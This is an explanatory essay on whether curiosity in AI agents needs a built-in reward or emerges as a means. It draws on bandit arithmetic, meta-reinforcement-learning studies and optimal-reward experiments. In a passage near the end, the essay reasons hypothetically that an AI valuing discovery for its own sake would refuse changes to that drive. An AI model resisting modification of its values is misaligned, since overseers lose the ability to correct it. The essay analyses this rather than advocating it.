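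In *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), a chart from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), robots learned to follow commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Those with a curiosity reward learned significantly faster, particularly on complicated tasks. This is good evidence that building in curiosity helps, but neither it nor the earlier evidence proves that an agent without such a reward can't explore.

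### Starting from nothing

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an agent needs the drive from the start. An agent that already knows a good deal can work out that exploring will help it, but one that knows nothing cannot, so something else must push it towards the unfamiliar. Byrnes thinks the drive could probably be switched off later, once the agent has learned from experience that finding things out is useful.

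An example in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) shows how severe the problem is. A baby of eight or nine months sees a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. To reach it, the baby would have to push a chair over and climb on it, but it can't yet stand, and to a crawling baby a chair is an obstacle. It can't estimate the chance that using the chair will work, because it can't yet think of the idea. If it simply tries to get closer to the sweets, it will end up at the foot of the cupboard with the box still out of reach. It does better to forget the sweets, play for several months, and come back when it can walk and push furniture.

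This argument is weaker for the household robot, which already knows about cupboards, chairs and people when its free afternoon begins. If it then explores because it has learned that exploring is useful, a built-in drive may have been needed only during training, or may never have been needed. The second possibility is part of the case for curiosity as a means.

Byrnes also responds to the suggestion that curiosity comes from how the brain's learning regions are organised, with no separate drive. On Byrnes's account, the brainstem and hypothalamus supply rewards, and most of the rest of the brain starts out untrained and learns from those rewards. Signals from the cortex can affect how reward is calculated, but some circuit must determine whether a given signal makes the animal approach, avoid or ignore what it is looking at. Similarly, a half-empty memory won't make the robot act until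 something connects it to the robot's choices.

### When memory runs short

In theories of built-in curiosity, capacity affects what an agent finds interesting, but this is not the effect the proposal depends on. If the cartoon dance takes 40 frames to repeat and the robot can remember only two, it may never detect the repetition. Its error then stays near 50, as it does for static, and a robot seeking learning progress stops watching both. With a larger memory, the same robot would find the dance worth watching.

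*Artificial Agency Program* gives a human example of the same limit: a person a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. The agenda's reward formula shows when a curious agent should get more capacity. The agent earns intrinsic reward by comparing an older and a newer version of its predictive model on the same stretch of observations and counting the improvement. It also pays for its resources:

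net reward = learning progress − cost of observing − cost of acting − cost of computing − cost of memory

Each cost has its own weight, and the agent tries to maximise its total net reward over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Suppose a robot is making 2 units of progress per step and has run out of memory. More memory would raise its progress to 5 and cost 1, so its net reward would rise from 2 to 4, and it should add the memory. If its memory were half empty, adding more would raise the cost without raising progress, so the robot shouldn't add any. If removing the empty half would save upkeep, and the robot didn't expect to need it, it should remove it.

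So a curious agent that is short of memory has a reason to get more, but spare memory doesn't give an agent a reason to be curious. Unused memory could still prompt curiosity through some mechanism that isn't in the formula. The nearest thing to such a mechanism is the built-in need to fill mental space that Bitking suggested.

One of the agenda's hypotheses does describe how curiosity could arise without a curiosity reward. Suppose an agent can't stop interacting with the world, has coarse or noisy senses, and uses up resources by acting, maintaining its memory and frequently revising its behaviour. Better predictions would save it wasted effort, so it might be forced to improve them even without a reward for doing so. But this gives the proposal little support, because such an agent is under constant pressure and has no resources to waste, whereas the household robot has nothing to do until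 six and can stand by its charger using few resources. The hypothesis is also untested, and according to the agenda itself, tighter constraints might merely make behaviour collapse.

### A simple drive with general results

A defender of the proposal can concede that an agent may need a small built-in liking for learning progress and still argue that the proposal explains most of its curiosity. That liking is one line in a formula, and it doesn't specify any subjects. On this view, if the agent ends up studying both beetles and Byzantine coins, the breadth must come from its capacity, its free time and the world around it.

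Oudeyer's review describes a robot placed among objects it could learn to control and others it couldn't, such as a second robot that moved on its own. It could push a joystick, which moved a toy crane, which could push a ball. An engineer who rewarded it only for moving the ball would have waited a very long time, because random arm movements rarely touched the joystick and even more rarely got the crane to the ball. Forestier and colleagues let the robot set its own goals for the various objects and practise whichever brought the most learning progress. It played with its hand first and knocked the joystick by accident. Practising with the joystick led it to the crane, and then to the ball, all within a few hours and without anyone giving it that sequence.

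Simulated brains provide similar evidence. *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (Bownds, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Poli and colleagues, who measured how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored. They then built the same kind of curiosity into neural networks, which chose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise, and gave them physical constraints like a brain's. The curiosity and the constraints together were enough to produce a range of biological and cognitive features that nobody had designed in.

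A simple drive can have complicated results, but making this reply means giving up the original claim, because both experiments added a signal for curiosity. Hunger is also a simple drive with complicated results, but being able to cook doesn't make anyone hungry. The second ingredient in Poli and colleagues' study was constraint, so the study gives little support to the idea that spare capacity produces curiosity.

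A simple drive also does not guarantee general curiosity. Forestier's robot progressed from hand to ball because the objects on its table were connected, and the experimenters supplied its 20 tasks. Byrnes worries that an agent with only a curiosity drive might study Rule 110 for ever and ignore everything else, because it would keep making progress. Rule 110 is a simple rule for colouring rows of cells that generates endlessly complicated patterns. Byrnes suspects that people avoid this partly because they are also born with an attraction to faces and speech. Among language-model agents, Amayuelas and colleagues find some that choose actions for what they expect to learn, but none that fully chooses its own subjects. AutoDiscovery comes closest, choosing its own questions about datasets that people have supplied.

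The remaining part of the reply is about how far curiosity spreads once an agent has it. If two robots liked learning progress equally, the one with more memory could follow longer patterns and would take longer to run out of things it could learn. That is quite plausible, and Schmidhuber and Oudeyer could accept it without changing their theories.

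## Curiosity as a means that appears where it pays

On this view, an agent may explore even with β set to zero, because it has learned or worked out that exploring leads to things it already values. It stops when it has nothing more to gain by exploring.

Like the proposal, this view doesn't require a specially built drive. But on this view, once the laundry is done, the robot goes down to the cellar only if what it finds there is likely to be useful later.

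### Two levers

Researchers often study exploration with *bandit* problems, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. The agent repeatedly chooses which of several levers, or arms, to pull.

Suppose an agent can choose between two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B has a 0.3 probability of being the kind that always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives 0. The agent knows these odds but not which kind of B it has, and it could find out by pulling B once.

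If the agent has N pulls and stays with A, it earns 0.5N. If it tries B first, it has a 30 per cent chance of earning 1 on all N pulls. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first pull, goes back to A, and earns 0.5 on each of the other N − 1:

0.3 × N + 0.7 × 0.5 × (N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35

| Pulls (N) | Stay with A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |
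| 100 | 50.0 | 64.65 |

Exploring wins from N = 3, although the agent cares about nothing except the payments.

The same calculation gives the *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it finds something out before acting. Trying B once yields 0.3 on average, 0.2 less than pulling A, but it gives the agent a 30 per cent chance of an extra 0.5 on every later pull. That chance is worth 0.15 per pull, so the information is worth 0.15 × (N − 1), and the agent should explore when this exceeds 0.2.

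If the agent has no memory, it can't act on what the first pull revealed, so each pull of B is worth 0.3 on average and each pull of A is worth 0.5. Any mixture of the two earns less than A alone, however many pulls the agent has. If instead the agent keeps its memory but values no outcome, every payment counts as 0, so both strategies are worth 0. The agent then has no reason to pull B, though it might do so by accident.

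So memory and valuation both matter, as the proposal would suggest. Free time matters too, because it lowers the value of what the agent would otherwise do. If its only other option is to stand by a charger and earn 0, it should try B even on its last pull, since 0.3 is more than 0.

But the sum also depends on two numbers that the proposal leaves out, the number of later pulls and the 0.3 chance the agent gives the unfamiliar lever of paying. If that chance were 0.01, exploring wouldn't be the better choice until N = 100. The agent only has to remember whether B paid, so extra memory wouldn't change its choice.

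### Kittens, catbots and fleets

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern Branwen lists conditions that resemble the two-lever example applied to animals. The surroundings must contain novelty that neither evolution nor training could have dealt with in advance. If B were good on every machine, agents could be born pulling B. There must not be too much novelty, because if B changed at random after every pull, learning about it would be useless.

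The agent must also be able to turn what it learns into reward. Plants can't, and Branwen adds that herbivores aren't very curious either. The agent must remember what it learns and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old. If any one of these conditions is missing, curiosity is no longer useful and "ceases to emerge".

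Machines might meet the conditions less often than animals do. Branwen's first example is play. A kitten has to practise pouncing because an adult cat's brain can't be copied into it. A robot cat can leave the factory with a network that already pounces well, and then needs only seconds or minutes to adjust to the quirks of its own body. If Groos was right that animals evolved play as training for adult life, a machine that starts out trained can do without it.

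Similarly, a machine could learn without curiosity. It could learn from recordings of people, which already include many unwise actions, or from simulation. It could also add a little randomness to its actions or share experience with other machines in a fleet.

Suppose 1,000 robots face identical machines, so that B is good on all of them or on none, and each robot has two pulls. A robot on its own shouldn't try B, because it would expect to earn 0.95 over its two pulls, compared with 1 from the familiar lever. But if one robot tries B while the others wait for the result, the fleet expects to earn 1,299.65 from its 2,000 pulls instead of 1,000. Only one robot has to explore, so the other 999 don't need to be curious.

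In *posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, about 300 would act as though B were certainly good and the other 700 as though it were certainly a dud. Branwen compares such agents to closed-minded fanatics. The fleet explores very efficiently even though none of its robots is curious.

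This works only for knowledge that robots can share. The household robot may learn from the fleet's records how water usually gets into cellars, but no other robot has been in this one. If the damp matters, the robot has to go and look. Branwen allows for this, since a well-trained agent would have learned to investigate such local details quickly. A casual observer might think the agent was curious, and would then be surprised to see it stop as soon as the details no longer affected its reward.

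### An agent trained only to collect reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether exploration appears without any incentive to explore. They open with the example of a child playing hide-and-seek, who looks in unfamiliar places because what she learns may help her win later rounds. They expected a machine to need three things to explore this way: tasks that repeat, so that knowledge stays useful; memory of earlier attempts; and training that credits actions for rewards that arrive much later.

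The researchers adapted a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to read a record of past actions, observations and rewards and predict the value of each possible action. The agent took the action with the highest predicted value. Its objective was *greedy*, meaning that it counted only reward from the task, with no bonus for novelty or uncertainty. The agent met many different versions of each task so that it could learn how to adapt to a new one, an approach called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

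One task was a bandit with three arms, each with its own probability of giving a reward. After every episode there was a 1-in-n chance that the probabilities changed, so they lasted n episodes on average. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must get from a start square to a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t, and the grid also had a 1-in-n chance of changing after each episode.

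Scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the answer. With n = 30 and a memory of 1,024 tokens (the small units in which the model reads its record), the agent scored 0.704 on the bandit, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling and 0.499 for a simpler method that usually picks the arm that looks best and occasionally picks a random one.

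On Frozen Lake the agent scored 0.670. In one grid that Rentschler and Roberts examined closely, it gradually explored outward from the start square and later kept mostly to paths leading to the goal. In some runs, though, the agent never found the goal, and in others it wasted much of its time walking into walls.

Rentschler and Roberts then reduced the repetition:

| Average episodes before a change (n) | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
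|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

In a separate set of runs they kept n at 30 and reduced the memory:

| Memory (tokens) | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or without memory. That is plausible, but these scores measure whether exploring helped, not whether the agent explored. When n = 1, the bandit changes after every episode, so no agent could beat random choice. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.066 there. The bottom rows therefore show that exploring becomes useless, but an agent that kept exploring would have scored about the same.

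The memory results bear more directly on the proposal. On the bandit, the agent with 256 tokens of memory did at least as well as the agent with 1,024, so memory beyond what the task required didn't help. Frozen Lake needed a larger memory because its episodes are longer. Both agents always had a task, so these results don't test the proposal, but they show no sign of surplus memory producing anything by itself.

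The most surprising result came from removing credit for later rewards. A *discount factor* sets how much each later reward counts. In the two-lever example, a discount of 0.6 per pull means that the second reward counts for 0.6 of its value and the third for 0.36, so exploring is not the better choice until N = 6. With a discount of 0, the agent compares only 0.3 with 0.5 and takes A every time. Rentschler and Roberts therefore expected exploration to vanish at 0. The score did drop on Frozen Lake, from 0.670 to 0.408, but it hardly changed on the bandit.

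Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model explored because it was accidentally doing something close to Thompson sampling. Given the same evidence, a network that predicts the average reward of each arm should always pick the same arm. But a language model's predictions also depend on irrelevant details of the long record it is reading, so they vary much like random draws. When there is little evidence, the predictions vary widely and the agent tries different arms. As evidence builds up, they vary less. The agent's choices did start out varied and become more predictable, although Rentschler and Roberts admit that they have no theory establishing the mechanism.

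If they are right, this exploration wasn't a means to anything in training, since nothing linked trying an arm to the agent's later reward. That is awkward for the view that agents explore only where they have learned that exploring brings reward. It might encourage a defender of the proposal, because the exploration itself went unrewarded. But the agent explored only among three arms that it was already being rewarded for pulling.

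Another qualification is that the agent learned from records of random play that the researchers had generated beforehand, so the exploration during training was random and not the agent's own. From this training, the agent developed its own way of exploring, which it used afterward.

### When exploring would pay and the agent never learns it

Random records may have kept that agent from settling permanently on not exploring. In *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2024), Norman and Clune found that agents trained on total reward can do this even in tasks where exploring would earn them much more.

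The two levers show how this happens. The earlier sum assumed that the agent always makes proper use of what it learns. A network at the start of training doesn't. Suppose that after trying B it picks the better arm with probability q and the worse one otherwise. Each later pull is then worth:

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5q) + 0.7 × 0.5q = 0.15 + 0.5q

Staying with A yields 0.5 per pull, and exploring can't beat that unless q is above 0.7. An untrained agent that chooses at random has a q of 0.5, so it does worse by exploring, however many pulls it has. Training therefore teaches it to avoid B. It then gets no practice at using what B would have taught it, so q never rises.

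Norman and Clune used a bandit with one arm that always gave a reward of 0.5 and others that gave 0 on average, though some gave more than 0.5. Each game lasted 100 pulls. In four of five training runs, RL², a standard method of meta-reinforcement learning, pulled the safe arm every time and scored 50. Thompson sampling scored 123.3. When the researchers cut the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² did well, which suggests that it could learn to explore as long as exploring didn't require giving up immediate reward.

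The failure was even clearer in a maze with three reward locations. Each had a 30 per cent chance of giving +1 and otherwise gave −1, so a first visit returned −0.4 on average. An agent that remembered the good locations and went back to them could score up to 0.64 over four episodes. RL² and another leading method learned to spin on the spot in every run. HyperX, which adds a bonus for novelty and gradually withdraws it during training, scored 0.07, so a temporary novelty bonus didn't solve the problem either.

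Norman and Clune solved this by training two policies. One exploits what the agent already knows to get as much reward as possible. The other explores, and is rewarded when the exploiting policy does better afterwards. Together they scored 127.7 on the bandit and 0.47 in the maze. The exploring policy gets no reward for knowledge that doesn't help, so its curiosity is still only a means, and a designer had to separate exploring from exploiting.

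All this weakens the claim that curiosity appears where it is useful. If a household robot is bad at using what it learns, exploring may usually end in wasted time or a broken vase. Training would then teach it to stand by the charger, even if a more capable robot in the same house would benefit from exploring.

### Language models with a second chance

Most reinforcement learning for language-model agents scores each attempt separately. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead scored attempts together, giving the model Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same problem. After each failure, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong, which it could read before trying again. Its parameters stayed fixed between attempts.

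They credited each attempt with its own reward, plus 0.6 of the next attempt's reward and 0.36 of the reward from the one after that. They also applied a discount within each attempt. A first attempt that fails but leads to success on the second therefore gets credit of about 0.6, while ordinary training would give it 0.

The table compares this with the best ordinary method tested. It shows the percentage of problems solved within one, two and three attempts in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop.

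| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and the shop, the new training made the first attempt worse and the later ones much better. This is the same trade-off as trying B first. In Sokoban, the first attempt did not get worse, perhaps because the whole board is visible and there is less to find out.

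The word "induces" in the title may be a little strong. Jiang and colleagues measured how varied the model's attempts were and found the most variety before any reinforcement learning. Ordinary training removed much of it, and training across attempts removed less. So part of what they call exploration was variety that the model already had and that training across attempts preserved. Variety alone wasn't much use, since the model solved few of the problems before reinforcement learning.

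What the model kept in memory mattered more than how much it kept. It solved 80.5 per cent of Minesweeper boards within three attempts when it kept only its notes, but 74.4 per cent when it also kept the full record of earlier attempts. The same pattern held in the other two tasks. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the notes gave more focused guidance. This is another case where extra material in memory didn't help, though having extra material in memory is different from having spare capacity.

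The habit of learning from early attempts also transferred to some new tasks. In ALFWorld, a household described entirely in text, the team trained the model on four kinds of chore and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling something, compared with 58.1 per cent after ordinary training. On tasks that involved putting away two objects, it succeeded on 50.2 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent. This is modest generality, since all six kinds of chore take place in the same kind of house. Later work, such as *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), also gives the model repeated attempts with fixed parameters.

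If exploration depends on whether it is useful, training on single attempts should do little to encourage it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that such training can even reduce it. They put models in three text worlds with no task, told them to explore, and counted how many of the important places, objects and possible actions they discovered within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent before reinforcement learning on tasks alone and 18.8 per cent afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model that has since been superseded, found 89.5 per cent, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison why it did better.

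Ye and colleagues also tested whether the discoveries were useful by giving each model's findings to a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, which then attempted a task. Claude's findings raised the copy's success rate by 8.6 points, while Qwen3-4B's own findings lowered it by 2.2 points. Exploring poorly was therefore worse than not exploring, much as it is for the beginner with a q of 0.5.

They then mixed task training with a reward for discovering things. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent even without a chance to explore beforehand, and to 79.5 per cent with one. This supports building curiosity in, at least as a practical matter. It doesn't refute the view that curiosity is a means, because the model trained only on the task never had a second attempt to use what it found.

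Retries can produce exploration even without a memory of earlier attempts, if the trainer scores the best of several tries. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, give the example of two arms, exactly one of which pays 1. The second arm is the right one with probability 0.75. An agent with one try should always choose it. But if the agent gets two tries and only the better one counts, repeating the same choice is pointless. It has to fix its odds in advance, and it does best by choosing the second arm three-quarters of the time:

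0.75 × (1 − 0.25²) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.75²) = 0.8125

The researchers turned this into a training method and tried it on Craftax, a large survival game. It reached 11.87 per cent of the maximum score without a bonus for exploring. Ordinary methods reached about 9.3 per cent without a bonus and up to 11.85 per cent with one. Nishimori and colleagues note that the behaviour in their games looked more like varied action than a planned search for information. Scoring the best of several tries is itself a way of rewarding variety, but the agent is still rewarded only with points, and the variety disappears when no uncertainty is left.

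### Working out what is worth knowing

None of these agents had to calculate the value of information, because training gave them habits that worked. A sufficiently capable mind could do the calculation explicitly, and that is the basis of a broader argument against expecting machines to be curious for curiosity's sake.

Soares makes the argument by comparing curiosity with the instinct to survive. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay out of the road, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it. It doesn't need to fear death to act on that reason. Similarly, a capable AI would need to notice when something surprises it and keep investigating until it had an explanation. People do this out of curiosity, but a machine might do the same work without it.

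Yudkowsky and Soares, in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, reply to the objection that some discoveries are useful in ways nobody could have predicted. For example, you might dig up an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find treasure. A creature that investigated only when it could name the benefit would not have dug there.

Their answer is that people don't investigate everything. They investigate a squawking noise from the bathroom at once, give a discoloured patch of ground a little attention, and don't check each morning that their hands are still attached. These instincts reflect what has tended to be worth investigating, and a machine could learn the same lesson from experience. It could always investigate squawking, look into odd patches when that took little effort, and spend some time on subjects that seemed unimportant. It might do better than people, who have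 often preferred stories about Thor to the physics of lightning.

A machine like this would be generally curious, but only as a means to its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore compatible with a household robot that studies moths all afternoon, though it implies that the robot would stop if it came to expect nothing useful from studying them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such a mind would not choose to become curious in the fuller sense. Their example is an AI that wants only to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It may correctly predict that if it gave itself a love of discovery, it would enjoy the result and never want to go back. But it would also predict that it would use some resources for discovery that it could have used for cubes. That is a loss by its present standards, so it declines. They compare the offer to a pill that makes you love opening car doors.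 You already open car doors when you want to get into a car, and loving it wouldn't help you get your shopping done.

They say the same about boredom. Their example is an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe once, then eat the best one for the rest of time. The agent with two levers behaves the same way. If lever B gives a reward, the agent pulls it until the game ends. A person would find this unbearable, but nothing is wrong with it by the agent's standards.

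Part of the argument is that human-style curiosity is an inefficient way to find things out. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give this some support in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They describe a machine on which several common curiosity rewards lead an agent to watch a display of random digits and colours and skip an inspection that would have told it something about the world. But they also prove that some rewards based on information gained avoid this mistake under certain conditions, so the inefficiency belongs to particular drives, and a designer could pick a better one.

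Calculating what is worth investigating also takes time. With two levers the calculation is short, but a house contains thousands of things to investigate, and finding out about one changes the value of finding out about the others. An agent with limited time would have to use rules of thumb, and "look into whatever is unfamiliar" is a fairly good one. Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to rules of thumb, but they would say that the agent should treat the rule as a tool and revise it when it stops working.

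It is harder to explain how an agent gets to the point where it can do any of this. As Byrnes argued, an agent that knows nothing can't work out that exploring will help it. Norman and Clune's spinning agents show that reward alone may not get it to start exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares focus mainly on what a superintelligence would choose, and their argument is most convincing there. It is much less informative about which habits an AI would pick up on the way.

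### Habits that outlast their purpose

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as happened to humans. In a footnote, they add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. They doubt that these would look much like human curiosity.

The concession matters because nothing in training marks a behaviour as a means or an end. Two agents could learn to play the two-lever game in different ways. One calculates the value of information, and the other likes pulling B when it doesn't know what B does. If every game in training lasted at least three pulls, both agents would try B first and earn the same amount, so training would not favour either. Their choices differ only in shorter games. With a single pull, the calculating agent takes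 A, while the other takes B and loses 0.2 on average. Training that included plenty of these short games would tend to remove the liking, but it could persist if training had none.

The same difference suggests a test for the household robot. Its owners tell it that they will dismantle it and wipe its records at six o'clock, and that nobody will ever use anything it learns this afternoon. If it explores only as a means, it has no reason to climb to the attic. If it goes up anyway, either it likes finding things out or it is following a habit that the news didn't change.

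A machine that did acquire such a liking might not keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. That seems right if the AI regards the drive as a tool. But if it values discovery for its own sake, their argument about the titanium cubes implies that it would keep the drive. The AI would predict that without its love of discovery it would spend less time discovering things, which it would now count as a loss. It would therefore refuse the change for the same reason that the cube-maker refused to become curious. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their conclusion is about AIs that start without any seed of such a value. Whether training plants one depends on the training method, and reasoning about ideal minds can't settle it.

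On this account, a robot could still go up to the attic on a free afternoon with no use for anything it finds there, much as the proposal predicts. But it would have got the habit from thousands of earlier games in which exploring helped, not from its empty notebook. A second robot with the same memory, valuation and free afternoon, but trained only on jobs that it did once and never saw again, might well stay by the charger.

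## Whether the goals would still be the designer's

According to the designer objection, a robot's curiosity is really its manufacturer's, because whoever sets an agent's valuation also sets what the agent finds interesting. A robot that climbs to the attic on a free afternoon chose to go there, but it judged the attic by a standard that came from someone else. Somebody decided that damage is bad and a child's laughter is good, or ran the training that left the robot with a liking for unopened doors.

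The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the AI systems built so far want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and that if nobody asks them anything they will sit there for ever. Research practice gives him some support. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that the reward in reinforcement learning usually comes from a function that a person wrote. The theory doesn't offer another source, because it takes the reward signal as given and leaves aside the processes that generate it, as Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*.

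### Why a valuation needs a starting point

Many reinforcement learning agents learn by comparing what happens with what they expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's estimates of value before and after it, and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the agent raises its estimate of V(s). Suppose the robot puts a value of 2 on standing at the bird feeder. A child laughs, giving a reward of 1, and the robot is still at the feeder afterwards. With γ at 0.9, δ is 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0.8, so the robot now values the feeder more.

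If a second robot has the same memory and learning rule, but all its rewards and initial estimates are 0, then δ stays 0 whatever the robot sees. Learning can spread value from the laughter to the feeder, and from the feeder to the bag of seed, but it can't create value where there was none. This is the best argument for the designer objection, and it applies however much memory the robot has.

In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Berg (2026) argues that learning from experience requires a goal, a way of choosing actions, a way of telling whether the outcome brought the goal closer, and a way of adjusting behaviour. Berg defines *valence*, the positive or negative quality of an experience, as prediction error relative to a goal. For example, cool water feels pleasant to someone who is overheated and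 unpleasant to someone who is chilled, because it moves one body toward its target temperature and the other away from it. Similarly, the patch on the cellar wall is bad only for a robot whose valuation favours dry walls.

The definition can't simply equate valence with δ. Berg says an agent that expects a large penalty and gets it feels bad without being surprised, but in the formula above a fully expected penalty gives a δ of 0. Berg also identifies this kind of evaluation with conscious feeling. That claim is far more disputed, and the designer objection doesn't depend on it.

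Berg leaves open whether the pleasure of eating involves comparing an outcome with a goal or is a more primitive reaction, good or bad, to a sensation. If it is only a reaction, an agent could like things without having goals. But that wouldn't answer the objection, because something still had to make sugar taste good.

### Choosing a reward for somebody else

A designer who has to supply a reward might simply reward the result they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), treated the choice as a problem to solve, and with Sorg they developed the idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). (Its subtitle, *An Evolutionary Perspective*, distinguishes it from the 2005 paper of the same name.) The best reward is

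r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of rewards the agent could have. To test a reward r, the designer draws an environment at random from the range the agent might face and lets the agent live there, learning to get as much r as it can. The designer then scores h, the record of that life, with the *fitness* F, which might be the number of meals eaten. E is the average of this score over many such lives. The agent works only for r, even though the designer cares about F.

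One of the candidate rewards in R is given only for fitness, so the best candidate can never do worse than that one. The interesting cases are those where it does better.

Singh and colleagues tested this with two boxes of food in a grid of 36 squares. The boxes stood in two of the four corners and stayed there throughout an agent's life, but their positions varied between lives. An agent could walk, open a box or eat. After opening a box, it had to eat on the next step or lose the food. An open box had a 1-in-10 chance of closing at each step, and when food was available, every closed box contained some. An agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate.

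In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. These were the best ones when food came late:

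| Agent's situation | Best reward overall | Best reward for food alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best overall reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 at almost every step but only 0.01 when a box is half-open, so opening boxes is penalized slightly less than anything else it can do. It spends the foodless half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and by the time food arrives it has already learned to reach and open them. The agent with a reward for food alone loses 0.01 per step whatever it does in that half, so it has no lasting reason to go near a box.

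The difference continued after the food arrived. The first agent ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while the second mostly stayed near one and waited for it to close. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

The half without food is similar to the household robot's free afternoon, except that the agents counted as hungry throughout. Both agents had the same memory and the same empty time. The reward determined which of them played with the boxes, as one would expect if the designer objection is right.

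But the reward didn't contain everything the agent came to care about. The boxes moved between lives, so the reward couldn't encode their locations, and each agent had to learn them. Barto makes the general point that evolution can build in a liking for whatever stays useful from one generation to the next, and that learning deals with what stays constant within a single life. A manufacturer could give every robot a taste for opening things, but it couldn't have given this one an interest in the piano on the landing, because it didn't know the piano was there.

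### Curiosity as a remedy for a bad memory

In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in three dead-end corridors, nine squares in all. There was always one worm, at the end of one corridor. When the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached the right square, and it didn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked. The possible rewards were

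reward = a × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action at once gives a c of 1 and earns nothing from the second term. Returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9b.

The best weights were 0.147 for worms (a) and 0.989 for variety (b), so a designer who wanted the agent to eat worms did best by rewarding variety nearly seven times as heavily. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for worms ate about one, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61, and the agent with the best weights ate about 409.

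Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors to ask why a reward for variety helps. They added an agent that kept track of which places it had checked since its last meal and took this into account when planning. These are the results from longer runs:

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Paid only for worms | 0.01 |
| Random movement | 6 |
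| Paid for worms and variety | 75 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115 |

The reward for variety made up for much of the damage done by a poor memory, but the agent with the better memory did even better without that reward.

In another test the agent could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. No plan in these corridors needed more than eight steps. If the agent couldn't plan at all, it moved at random and no reward made any difference. If it could plan eight or nine steps, it did as well as possible when rewarded only for worms. If it could plan only some of the steps, rewarding variety helped a great deal, sometimes as much as being able to plan two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of giving an agent a separate reward shrinks as its limits disappear. Sorg later wrote a dissertation on choosing rewards for limited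 agents, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

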